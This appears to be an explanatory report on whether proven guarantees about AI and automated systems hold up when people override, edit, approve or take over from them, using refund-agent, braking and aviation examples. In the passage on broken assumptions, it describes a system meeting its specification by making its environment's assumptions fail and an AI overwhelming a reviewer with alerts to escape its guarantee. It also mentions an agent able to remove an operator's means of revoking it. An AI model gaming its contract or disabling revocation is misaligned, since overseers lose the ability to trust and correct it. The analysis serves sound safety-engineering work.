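# Whether Proven Guarantees About an AI System Survive Human Override and Intervention

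## What a proof about an AI system covers, and how people can intervene

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking every step, to show that a program or machine meets a precise description of what it must do. Chip designers use it routinely, and researchers have also applied it to operating systems, aircraft software and, more recently, systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI). A proof covers every case its premises allow, including cases that nobody has tested.

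Here, a *guarantee* is a proven property of a component. It holds whenever the proof's *assumptions* hold. These are conditions on the component's surroundings that the proof relies on but does not establish. Some assumptions concern hardware or the laws of motion. Others concern people, because people can usually overrule an AI system, change it, approve its outputs or take over from it.

Designers cannot always avoid the difficulty by preventing human intervention. The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's rule that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and halt it in a safe state. The National Law Review reports that this duty applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and credit assessment from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned.

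### Models, specifications and assumptions

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) list three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. A "model" here is a mathematical description, which may or may not describe a trained AI model. A verification tool then reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool usually provides a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the property. The environment is whatever lies outside the system and can affect it. Where a human and a machine share control, as in a semi-autonomous car, Seshia and colleagues count the human as part of the environment, the system, or both.

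The description can differ greatly from the real machine. ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. To choose its advice, it uses a lookup table that defines more than 29 million regions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, call direct verification of the implementation infeasible. They instead prove that certain regions of flight are safe. Advice is safe if every permitted way of following it keeps the aircraft inside such a region.

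Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. A language model reads each complaint and proposes an amount. Nobody can be sure what it will propose, so the shop places a short program, the check, between the language model and the payment system. The check passes amounts up to 100 dollars and rejects anything larger. The shop then proves that the agent never issues a refund of more than 100 dollars. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells this kind of arrangement, and its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the language model as untrusted and to enforce limits outside it.

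The sentence about 100 dollars is the *specification*, the precise statement of what the system must do. Specifications are easy to get wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but the formal rule beneath it permits only amounts below 500. A system proven to obey this rule would still refuse a refund of exactly 500 dollars. The shop's specification also has a gap, because it caps each refund but not the total for an order, so two refunds of 80 dollars on the same order satisfy it.

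A proof also depends on its assumptions. The shop's proof assumes that the running code is the same as the code in the proof, and that the payment provider sends the amount it receives. The newsletter Computer Things gives the general form as "assuming Y is true, X is also true". Its example is binary search, a fast way of finding an item in a list that works correctly only if the list is sorted. It adds that engineers sometimes include an assumption only to make the proof easier, so the program may still work after the assumption fails. When an assumption fails, the proof no longer supports the property, and someone has to check whether the property still holds.

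Good verification projects publish their assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those behind the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware). The proof extends down to the kernel's code, but it assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code are correct on one type of processor, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it, so the proof already depends on what people do.

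There is decent evidence that failures tend to occur where a proof's coverage ends. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running more than 105 million automated tests on compression software that AI agents had written and proved correct in the proof language Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find a crash in an unverified file reader and a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof assumes to be correct. The tests covered one program and looked for crashes and memory errors, so they are no evidence that the specification was right.

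### Invariants, safety and liveness

The shop's proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted step keeps true. Let L be the list of all refunds the agent has issued. The invariant is that every entry in L is at most 100. It holds at the start because L is empty. Only one kind of step adds an entry to L, and the check allows that step only for amounts up to 100, so the invariant still holds afterwards. By induction, it holds after any number of refunds, and the proof uses no facts about the language model.

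A *safety property* states that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never issues a refund above 100 dollars. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens, for example that every refund request eventually gets an answer. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave liveness its formal definition and distinguished the two by whether later events can still satisfy the property. A safety property fails at an identifiable moment, such as when the agent issues a 150-dollar refund, and no later event can make the property true again. A liveness property never fails at a finite point, because the answer may still come.

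A safety proof uses an invariance argument like the one above, while a liveness proof must show that the system cannot postpone the good event forever, for instance because the queue ahead of a request keeps getting shorter. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A shop that checks only one half can be misled, because an agent that refuses every customer still meets the cap.

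Invariants are the easiest properties to verify, according to the essay *safety and liveness*, and engineers often turn more complicated properties into invariants by adding a variable that records the past. The list L is one such variable.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A proof about a program shows that the code meets its specification on every input the assumptions allow, as with the refund check or the seL4 kernel. A proof about a controller in a physical model shows that a machine stays safe as long as the equations describe its motion and surroundings well enough. A proved statistical bound shows that the chance of a particular error stays below a stated figure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), for example, bounds how often a person who questions a language model will accept a false claim.

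The physical kind is the least familiar, and a toy case from Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the idea. A car at position x and speed v approaches a stop sign at position m. It can brake at rate b or accelerate at rate A, and it may go up to ε seconds before it chooses again. The controller may always brake. It may accelerate only if

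2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

The condition follows from school physics. After accelerating for ε seconds, the car has travelled vε + Aε²/2 and is moving at v + Aε, so it needs another (v + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. The two distances together must be at most m − x, and multiplying by 2b gives the inequality. The invariant is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means the car always has room to stop.

The theorem holds if the brakes deliver the braking deceleration b, if the car has the correct location of the sign, and if every acceleration comes from the controller. The model does not include a driver pressing the accelerator.

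### Four ways to intervene

In an *override*, a person replaces or cancels an action the AI has chosen. Suppose the shop's agent chooses a refund of 60 dollars, and an employee who thinks the customer deserves more sends 150 from a separate payment console. The guarantee about the agent still holds, because the agent issued nothing above 100, but the shop has still paid 150. If the console had sent the employee's figure through the same check, the payment would have failed. Whether the cap covers an override therefore depends on whether the override enters before or after the check. Cancelling a refund cannot push a payment above 100, but it may leave a customer without an answer, which would violate the liveness property.

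An *edit* changes the verified thing: its code, model, settings or specification. If an engineer raises the limit in the check from 100 to 200, the old theorem is still true, but it describes a program that the shop no longer runs. Other edits preserve the guarantee. The shop can install a newer language model, because the proof used no fact about the model, as long as refunds still pass through the check. It can also lower the limit to 50, because any refund of at most 50 is also at most 100. Someone has to make such an argument for every edit, however small it looks. Fulton and colleagues cite the fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX and of Uber's self-driving car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that safety survives small modifications.

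In an *approval*, a person certifies an output or action before it can take effect. If an employee must press a button to approve each refund, a payment requires both an amount of at most 100 and the employee's approval. The cap therefore holds even if the employee presses the button without reading. An attentive employee can check things the proof doesn't cover, such as whether the customer was owed the money.

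If approval can instead replace the check, a 150-dollar refund goes out whenever an employee agrees. The provable property is then only "no refund above 100 dollars without approval", and the shop relies on the employee's judgement alone for larger refunds. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, distinguishes this kind of exception from a change to the policy. A user's approval permits the exact action on the screen, once. A lasting permission requires an amendment to the policy, and neither an approval nor an amendment can lift the rules in a root policy.

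A *handover* passes control from the AI to a person or back. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a dishonest customer tried to divert a refund to a different payment account. The agent, working under a formal rule, refused and passed the case to a human. The agent's guarantee held, but it did not limit what the human did next.

Handing a case back to the agent can cause worse problems than taking it away. Suppose the shop closes the gap in its specification and proves that refunds on one order never exceed 100 dollars in total. During a handover, an employee refunds 90 dollars by hand, and the agent's records do not show it. When the agent takes the case back, it finds a total of zero and refunds another 60 dollars. Every step of its program ran as proved, but the proof assumed that the records were complete, so the shop has now refunded 150 dollars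 on the order.

For handovers, "a person eventually takes the case" is a liveness property, so a week on hold does not violate it. Rules for real services therefore tend to set deadlines. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back. A deadline turns the promise into a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be met later. A proof about the chatbot's code can establish this property only with an assumption about how many staff are free.

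### Component or whole system

In most of these cases, the shop proved a claim about one component but wanted a guarantee about the whole system. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains the difference using a robot that searches a grid for a person. The robot's program alone is enough to prove that the robot either comes to register a sighting or visits every square. Proving that it actually finds the person requires further assumptions, such as that its sensors detect people accurately. Similarly, a proof that the agent never issues more than 100 dollars guarantees that the shop never pays out more than 100 dollars on a refund only if every refund goes through the check. That assumption is false when the employee issues refunds from the separate console.

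Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the entire system, since that is often easier to state than the correct behaviour of a learned component. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes verifying a complete human-robot system as unrealistic, because people vary so much and physical systems are uncertain. The two views are compatible if the specification covers the whole system and the proof represents the human as a list of explicit assumptions.

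ACAS X has such a list. Its safe regions exclude a near collision only as long as the pilot follows the advice. Under the specification, the pilot has 5 seconds to respond to an initial advisory and must then accelerate vertically at a quarter of gravity or more. For a strengthened advisory, the pilot has 3 seconds and must accelerate at a third of gravity or more. An investigator can measure whether a pilot met those figures. The shop's first version of the refund proof contains no such figures and doesn't state its assumption about employees. Anyone who relies on either kind of guarantee has to ask whether the proof establishes the property for the component or for the whole system, and what it assumes about the person.

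## Combining the AI's guarantee with assumptions about the human

Once someone has written down what a proof assumes about a person, as the designers of ACAS X did for the pilot, an engineer can combine those assumptions with the machine's guarantee using *assume-guarantee reasoning*. The engineer treats the person as one more component and proves a property of the whole system by checking that each component's guarantee satisfies the others' assumptions.

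### Contracts

A *contract* for a component is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about everything outside the component and G is what the component guarantees in return. *Contract-based Design* (Phan-Minh, 2021) treats both as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a full record of one run. A component satisfies its contract if each of its behaviours either breaks A or meets G, which is the logical condition A ⇒ G.

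The shop wants refunds on one order never to exceed 100 dollars in total. Its agent and its employee might have these contracts:

- Agent. A1: whenever the agent acts on an order, the records list every refund employees have made on it, and the payment provider sends the exact amounts. G1: the agent never issues a refund that takes the order's total above 100.
- Employee. A2: the payment console can write to the records. G2: the employee records every manual refund before the agent next acts on the order.

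*Composition* combines the two. The joint guarantee is G1 and G2 together. The joint assumption, A, is the weakest condition for which A with G2 implies A1, and A with G1 implies A2. Choosing the weakest lets the system work in the widest range of surroundings. In the shop, A is that the console can write to the records and that the provider sends exact amounts. A does not include the agent's assumption that the records are complete, because the employee's guarantee already ensures it.

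*Refinement* determines whether one contract can replace another. Contract C refines contract C′ if C assumes no more than C′ and guarantees no less whenever the assumption of C′ holds. The shop's real aim is that the total never exceeds 100. The joint contract does not refine this aim, because an employee can refund 150 dollars by hand and record it faithfully. The employee's contract needs another clause requiring that no manual refund take the total above 100.

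Refinement also applies to new versions of the agent. Suppose an updated agent acts on orders while employees still have them open, so it needs employees to record each refund within a second. It guarantees the same cap, but its contract assumes more about the employees and so does not refine the old one. Employees who followed the old procedure would now break the assumption.

An engineer can also start from the system's goal and calculate what the person must do, using an operation called the *quotient*. It gives the weakest requirement on a missing component that still makes the whole system correct. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, use it to write requirements for software that a language model will produce, but the algebra also applies to a person. If the system's contract is (A, G) and the AI's is (A1, G1), the person can assume that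 A holds and that the AI keeps its contract, and must ensure that G and A1 hold.

People who write instructions easily forget A1. For example, "Never take an order above 100 dollars" states the shop's goal but omits the record-keeping. The employee who left a 90-dollar refund out of the records during a handover obeyed that instruction, yet the order's total reached 150. Damera and colleagues prove that requirements which state only the goal are unsound in general. In their case study, a warehouse robot must reach a dock while staying 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. Its perception software locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly, so a controller designed only for the goal can turn too fast and make the position reports it depends on inaccurate. They also prove that tests with idealised stand-ins for the neighbouring components cannot expose this fault.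 By the same logic, a shop that trains its staff on a simulated agent with perfect records would never see the 150-dollar total.

### When the person breaks the assumption

An implication is true whenever its first half is false. If an employee doesn't record a refund, A1 is false, so the agent satisfies its contract *vacuously*, whatever it does next. The proof is still correct, but the shop has no protection.

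The AI may even cause an assumption about the human to fail, which releases it from its guarantee. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a football coach who promises to win provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player. Their formal example is a system that must grant every request at the next step. It may assume that requests never stop coming and that nobody repeats a request before a grant. If the system grants nothing, then after the first request either another arrives before a grant or no more arrive. Either way an assumption fails, so the system has met its specification. Software that generates programs from specifications can find such solutions because the specification permits them.

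A similar problem could arise with people. An AI whose guarantee depends on a reviewer reading every alert would satisfy its contract by sending more alerts than anyone can read. The quotient suggests that, to prevent this, the AI's own requirement must include any limit the reviewer's contract assumes, such as at most 20 alerts an hour. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a proposal for contracts on high-risk AI agents, lists the reviewer's workload, the queue length and a response deadline among the contract terms.

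Assumptions can also contradict each other. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a guarantee that an operator can always revoke an agent's authority, combined with an interface rule that lets the agent remove every means of revoking it. Anything can be proved from contradictory premises, so a proof that relies on them is worthless. A tool can often check that the assumptions are consistent, but consistent assumptions may still be false of the people who use the system.

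### Promises that depend on each other

The shop's agent and employee each need the other to keep the records complete and the total within 100. Suppose each promises to do so as long as the other does. Over a whole run, relying on these promises is circular. If neither does so, both contracts are still satisfied, because each applies only if the other party does its part.

The reasoning is no longer circular if each promise covers one step more than it relies on. Each side promises that if the other has kept its promise up to step n, it will keep its own up to step n + 1. At the start there are no refunds, and neither side has broken its promise. If both have kept their promises up to step n, each side's assumption about the other has held, so both keep their promises up to step n + 1. By induction, neither ever breaks its promise. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous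 systems with full information* (2015) credits the computer scientists Misra and Chandy with introducing this style of reasoning for safety properties of distributed systems.

The induction depends on what can happen within one step. If the agent and the employee both see a recorded total of 40 and each refund 60 at the same moment, both have acted correctly on what they saw, but the total is now 160. The shop therefore has to lock the order so that only one of them can issue a refund at a time.

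Reading the guarantee step by step also removes part of the coach's excuse. Bloem and colleagues describe a common synthesis method in which the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as its environment keeps the safety assumptions. The system can no longer break a guarantee now because it will later cause an assumption to fail.

The same argument fails for liveness. Suppose the agent will eventually draft a refund if the employee eventually confirms the customer's claim, and the employee will eventually confirm the claim if the agent eventually drafts a refund. If each waits for the other forever, the customer never gets a refund, yet both contracts are satisfied because neither assumption ever comes true. Induction can't rule this out, because "eventually" sets no step by which either party must act.

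One solution is to order the obligations. *TaDA Live* (2019), a method for proving that concurrent programs finish, assigns each obligation to a numbered layer and lets a party wait only for obligations in lower layers. In the shop, the agent would have to draft the refund without waiting for anyone, and the employee could then wait for the draft. Deadlines work similarly. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which concerns computer networks, puts explicit times into the components' assumptions. A promise about minute 10 may rely on what happened by minute 5, and any chain of such promises must end at time zero.

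Even without circular reasoning, liveness assumptions are easy to get wrong. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, model a car in which a safety supervisor sends speed commands to the vehicle. The vehicle assumes that the supervisor commands motion again and again, which the supervisor guarantees if the road clears again and again. An earlier model had assumed only that urgent hazards kept ending and that warnings kept ending. Both assumptions can hold while hazards and warnings alternate forever, so the car never moves. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that moments with neither hazards nor warnings keep recurring.

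### A braking example and four verdicts

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears. An automatic controller can brake at 5 m/s². If it brakes at once, the car stops in v²/(2b) = 400/10 = 40 metres.

Now suppose the driver keeps control for 1.5 seconds before the controller acts. If the driver holds the speed, the car covers 30 metres in that time and needs another 40 to stop, for a total of 70. If the driver accelerates at 2 m/s², the car covers 32.25 metres and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/10 = 52.9 metres to stop, for a total of about 85. The inequality for the car at the stop sign gives the same figures, with the 1.5 seconds as ε and the driver's acceleration as A.

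These sums also give the weakest assumption about the driver. Let D be the distance to the obstacle, s the distance the car covers under the driver's control, and w its speed when the controller takes over. The car stops in time exactly when

s + w²/(2b) ≤ D.

With D = 70, this is weaker than "the driver does not accelerate". A driver who accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then brakes at 5 m/s² for a second stops within about 54 metres.

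No driver can work out that inequality in an emergency. The rule "Do not accelerate after the alarm" is stricter than necessary, but a person can follow it and an investigator can check it in the car's log. Damera and colleagues also choose a stricter requirement for their robot, whose controller learns the worker's position only from reports up to 0.40 seconds old. They replace the quotient with a stricter requirement about what the controller can observe, then check that this requirement refines the quotient.

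When a person can intervene, there are four possible verdicts on a guarantee. The braking example produces all of them:

| Distance to obstacle | Driver's behaviour during the 1.5 seconds | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | Anything up to the car's maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² | The car stops in time | Survives any human behaviour |
| 70 m | Does not accelerate | The car stops in time | Survives under a stated assumption |
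| 70 m | May accelerate at up to 2 m/s² | The car may hit the obstacle, at no more than 12.3 m/s | Survives in a weaker form |
| 30 m | Anything, including full braking | The car hits the obstacle | Fails |

A guarantee that "survives any human behaviour" still depends on assumptions about the machine. The car must be unable to accelerate faster than 2 m/s², a limit many cars can exceed, and the driver must be unable to prevent the controller from taking over. A designer can sometimes achieve such a guarantee by improving the machine. If the controller takes over after 1 second instead of 1.5, the car can stop within 69.4 metres even if the driver accelerates until the takeover. With 70 metres available, the guarantee then needs no assumption about whether the driver accelerates.

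The weaker form may be a less demanding property, such as the limit on impact speed, or a probability. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) starts from a requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from the one ahead in a given percentage of cases, with a given confidence. It then combines proofs about some components with simulated tests of others. Tests alone may give weaker figures than people expect. If the driver keeps the assumption in all of 30 independent trials, a bound used by Damera and colleagues gives 95% confidence only that the chance of a breach is at most 9.5%. This also requires the trials to match the conditions in which people will drive.

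The second verdict depends on someone stating the assumption, and researchers seldom state assumptions about people. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled each by subject. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the assumption labels. Human behaviour was among the rarer ones, each below 6%. The survey deliberately left out research on interaction between people and such systems, so part of the gap comes from the choice of papers. But if a proof about a car has no assumption about its driver, either the driver cannot affect the result or the list of assumptions is incomplete.

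### Designing for broken assumptions

Phan-Minh describes a garage in which robot valets park cars. The contract assumes that every valet works at a certain speed and guarantees a maximum waiting time. If one car has a flat tyre, its valet falls behind, the assumption fails, and the contract permits all the other valets to stop working. The designer could assume a much slower valet, but the guaranteed waiting time would then be too long to be useful.

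Bloem and colleagues give a similar case, an air traffic system that must work for fewer than 100 planes. When the 101st plane arrives, a system built only to satisfy the implication may stop serving any of them. Responding a little more slowly, or ignoring only the extra plane, would be much better. Engineers call this *graceful degradation*, meaning that a weaker guarantee still holds when an assumption fails.

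A designer can write the weaker guarantee into the contract as a second pair of assumption and guarantee. For the car at 70 metres, the first pair would be "if the driver does not accelerate, the car stops in time", and the second "if the driver accelerates at up to 2 m/s², any impact is at 12.3 m/s or less". Phan-Minh's *reactive contracts* also cover a change of assumption in the middle of a run, requiring the system to start meeting the new assumption's guarantee as soon as that assumption applies. The system must therefore be able to tell from the first observation which assumption applies. This is hard with people, since a pilot who is about to answer an alert and a pilot who has fainted look the same for the first second.

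Another approach is to allow for a limited number of breaches. Bloem and colleagues describe *k-resilient* systems, which keep their guarantees if at most k breaches occur between quiet periods long enough for recovery. The shop could leave a margin by having its agent stop at a recorded total of 80 dollars, so that one forgotten manual refund of up to 20 dollars cannot lead the agent past 100. A nightly comparison with the payment provider's statement would find the missing entry and restore the margin.

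That comparison is a form of *monitoring*, or checking during operation whether an assumption still holds. Monitoring works for safety assumptions, but not for liveness assumptions such as "the pilot eventually answers". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), for instance, leaves such a contract open as long as a response could still come. An assumption about a person therefore needs a deadline before a machine can monitor it, and the deadline must leave enough time for the fallback to work. Logs still help people find out afterwards what went wrong. *GraphFlow* (2026), a system for verified workflows, records human decisions as assumptions so that auditors can replay them.

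### A pilot and a software copilot

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) includes a contract for a pilot. In its case study, a pilot flies a small passenger aircraft over a city with the help of a software copilot. The aircraft has three position sensors: GPS, a laser scanner and an inertial unit. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable. The copilot treats a sensor as reliable if its position reading roughly matches that of at least one other sensor. When the sensor in use fails this test, the copilot alerts the pilot and recommends a reliable one if there is one. It switches sensors only if the pilot agrees.

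The researchers described the aircraft, the copilot and the pilot in AADL, a language for modelling the architecture of embedded systems. They wrote the contracts in AGREE, a tool that checks whether the components' contracts imply the properties of the whole system. They put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose requirements on a human the way they can on software. The main one is that the pilot responds to every alert about an unreliable sensor at the next time step, by agreeing or disagreeing.

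Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved nine properties of the team, and these depend on the pilot to very different degrees. One property, that the pilot responds to alerts, only repeats the assumption. AGREE takes the contracts of the lowest-level components as true, as *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains, so the proof provides no evidence about pilots. Another property is that the sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees with the alert. This follows from the copilot's rule alone, so it holds whatever the pilot does.

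A third property does depend on the pilot's answer. Under this property, an unreliable sensor is in use only if the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

All nine results hold if both the copilot and the pilot meet their contracts. To check the copilot, the researchers translated its rules into the input language of a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible runs for violations. The translated properties did not match the AADL contracts exactly, so a small gap remains between what was checked and what the nine results rely on. The exercise still exposed errors. For example, the copilot did not check that the sensor it recommended was reliable, although its contract required this.

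No such check exists for the pilot, but the interface can enforce some of the requirements. The researchers suggest that the display could grey out the button for aborting a landing whenever the aircraft is not landing. The proof then relies on the display software instead of the pilot's discipline.

In a follow-up, *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) added the pilot's silence to the model as a fault, and two system requirements failed. One was the requirement that the pilot responds, which fails by definition, and the other was the property about unreliable sensors. In the tool's two-step counterexample, the sensor in use is unreliable and a reliable one is available, but the pilot neither agrees nor disagrees, so the aircraft continues to use the bad sensor.

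In Ganeriwala and colleagues' design, the copilot changes the sensor itself if the pilot does not respond within 5 seconds and the error falls within a safety threshold. With this fallback, the proof can assume less about the pilot, but the design treats silence as consent. The property also needs rewording, because it allows a silent pilot only one time step with an unreliable sensor, and the fallback may take 5 seconds. They scripted the pilot's responses in their learning experiments, so those results cannot show how often a real pilot would fail to answer.

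## Checking the assumptions about human behaviour

A proof about a person and a machine working together needs a mathematical description of what the person might do, called a *human model*. The guarantee holds only if the person behaves as the model allows, so someone has to choose a model and check it against real behaviour.

Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, judge human models considerably harder to build than models of the machine or its physical surroundings. They also separate simulation, which tests a system in particular scenarios, from formal analysis, which covers every case in the model. The set of behaviours a human model allows is therefore what matters for a proof. Real people will probably stay within a large set, but the property may then be impossible to prove. Shrinking the set makes the proof easier, but people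 will step outside it more often.

### Choosing a human model

The most cautious model assumes the person can do anything the machine physically permits, as if they were trying to cause an accident. A proof against such an *unrestricted adversary* needs no evidence about how people behave. The shop can prove its 100-dollar cap this way once every payment goes through the check. But in many systems, no controller can maintain the guarantee against every possible human action. Tumova and Dimarogonas point out in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems* (2015) that a collision is unavoidable if a pedestrian jumps right in front of a car.

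A *bounded adversary* may do anything within stated limits, like the driver who could accelerate at up to 2 m/s² before the automatic brakes took over. The engineer then needs evidence only that the person stays within those limits, and can sometimes build the limits into the machine.

A *task model* lists the steps of a job and the orders in which a person may do them. Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass insert typical human errors into such models and use a model checker to search for system failures that result from them. Suppose an employee who makes a manual refund must look up the order's total, enter an amount, send the payment and record it. If the model allows at most one skipped step, it has five runs: the correct one and four with an omission. If it allows up to two, it has 11 runs, and repeated or swapped steps add more. The model checker would find that skipping the recording step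 can lead to the 150-dollar order described earlier. It would not find the error of recording a refund on the wrong customer's order unless the analyst had included it.

A *probabilistic model* assigns each behaviour a probability, so the proof gives a probability of failure. This suits behaviour that is rare but possible, but the result depends heavily on how errors cluster. Suppose employees forget to record 1 refund in 100. If the lapses are independent, the chance that they forget two particular refunds is 1 in 10,000. If instead all the lapses happen on hectic days, which are one day in ten, employees forget 10% of refunds on those days. The average is still 1%, but the chance of forgetting two particular refunds on the same day rises to 1 in 1,000. A model can also use probabilities that are convenient but that nobody believes. Cleaveland and colleagues criticise an earlier probabilistic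 analysis of collision avoidance for assuming that the other aircraft wanders at random.

Some models include mental states such as workload, trust or boredom. Wang and Pinto find these useful in engineering but hard to define or measure directly. They report that workload has no commonly accepted formal definition, and that too little of it can also harm performance. Limiting alerts to 20 an hour therefore doesn't ensure that a reviewer pays attention, since a reviewer who sees one alert a week may do worse. An assumption about visible behaviour, such as "the reviewer answers within 30 seconds", is much easier to test than one about attention.

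### Learning a model from a simulated driver

An engineer can also derive the model from a simulation of human thought. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) does this for a driver following another car on a single-lane road. (HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and software control machinery together.) The simulated driver runs on ACT-R, a *cognitive architecture* (a program that imitates perception, memory and decision-making in cycles of about 50 milliseconds).

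The driver watches the *time headway* T, the gap to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. At each step of length Δt, the driver changes acceleration by

Δa = k₁ΔT + k₂(T − T\*)Δt,

where T\* is the headway the driver prefers and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The driver therefore eases off when the gap is shrinking or is already shorter than preferred.

This simulation is too complicated for a proof tool to handle, so the researchers replace it with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. A learning algorithm called L\* builds the automaton by feeding the simulated driver sequences of headway readings and recording the responses in a table. If two sequences lead to the same responses in every follow-up test so far, the algorithm treats them as leading to the same state. Once the table is complete enough to define an automaton, random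 tests compare the automaton with the simulation. Any mismatch goes into the table, and learning continues. With headway divided into four levels, the final automaton has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each level in each state.

The next step is to solve a *safety game*, in which the automatic controller plays against an opponent made up of the learned driver, the car ahead and sensor errors. In outline, a solver starts with the set of all safe states and repeatedly removes any state from which the opponent can force the game out of the set, until no more can be removed. If the starting state is still in the set, the controller has a *winning strategy*, a rule for choosing actions that keeps the game safe whatever the opponent does within the model.

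In the case study, the controller had to keep the following car behind the leading car until it reached its destination. The strategy does not change the driver's acceleration while the gap is comfortable. If the headway or the time to collision falls below a warning level, the controller prompts the driver to look again. If either falls below a critical level, the controller brakes the car.

The researchers then propose testing this strategy against the full ACT-R simulation. If the car breaks the safety rule, the learning algorithm uses the failed run to produce a better automaton, and the solver looks for a new strategy. If no winning strategy exists, the designers can give the controller more actions, such as harder braking, or refine the human model.

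The guarantee is that the controller keeps the car safe if the driver behaves as the learned automaton does. Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge that no finite automaton can reproduce the ACT-R driver exactly. Theirs is also deterministic, so it always responds the same way to the same history, whereas real drivers vary. Testing against the full ACT-R simulation can reveal where the automaton differs from it, but only in the runs tested. The researchers say that experiments with people are still necessary to find differences between the simulation and real drivers.

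The refinement is also not guaranteed to finish. Each new automaton may lead to a new strategy, which may put the simulated driver in situations that the automaton gets wrong. The researchers suggest stopping when performance reaches a threshold or the results stop changing much, but neither condition proves that the automaton is accurate. They did not apply the refinement loop in the case study, so its results show that the other steps can work together on a small problem but provide little evidence about real driving.

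Another difficulty is that the game assumes the controller can observe the driver's state, but a car cannot observe what its driver is thinking. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest estimating the state from signs such as gaze and facial expression. That would add the assumption that the estimates are accurate enough for the strategy to work.

### Finding the mildest rule for the person

If the controller cannot win the game against the person, the designer can restrict what the person does instead. Tumova and Dimarogonas give an algorithm for finding the mildest restriction that makes the system safe. They also model the machine and the person as players in a game, but assume that the person wants safety along with other aims.

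The central idea is an *adviser*, a function that lists the actions a person must avoid in each situation. An adviser is good if the machine has a winning strategy whenever the person follows the advice. It can't succeed by forbidding everything, because the definition requires that the game can always continue. Among the good advisers, the algorithm looks for a *least-limiting* one, meaning one with the lowest worst-case average restriction over a long run.

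One of their examples is an assembly bench where a person attaches part A to part B and a robot attaches part C to the same B, in either order. The system is unsafe if both handle the same B at once. Designers can program the robot not to reach for a part the person is holding, but they can't program the person. One safe rule would let the person touch only loose B parts and the robot only parts that the person had already joined to an A. A much milder rule, that the person must not reach for a part the robot is holding, still lets the person choose what to work on.

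The braking example shows why the advice should depend on the situation. The adviser need not forbid anything when the obstacle is 90 metres away, but at 70 metres it has to restrict acceleration. A blanket ban on accelerating would also be safe, but it would restrict drivers when there was no danger.

If the person ignores the advice and the situation is still recoverable, Tumova and Dimarogonas' method supplies new advice to fit the situation. This is more useful than a contract that lapses at the first breach. However, their measure counts restrictions and doesn't reflect how hard the advice is to understand or remember. They deliberately leave interface design to others. A least-limiting rule that changes every second could be harder to obey than a stricter one that never changes. Only observation can show which one people follow.

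### The standard pilot

Aviation has both a precise assumption about how pilots respond and records of how they did respond. The ACAS X figures for an initial advisory, a response time of 5 seconds and an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, also appear in the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard pilot model.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If it accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8.04 ft/s², it reaches that speed 25/8.04 = 3.1 seconds after the pilot acts. It gains about 39 feet in that time and then 25 feet every second.

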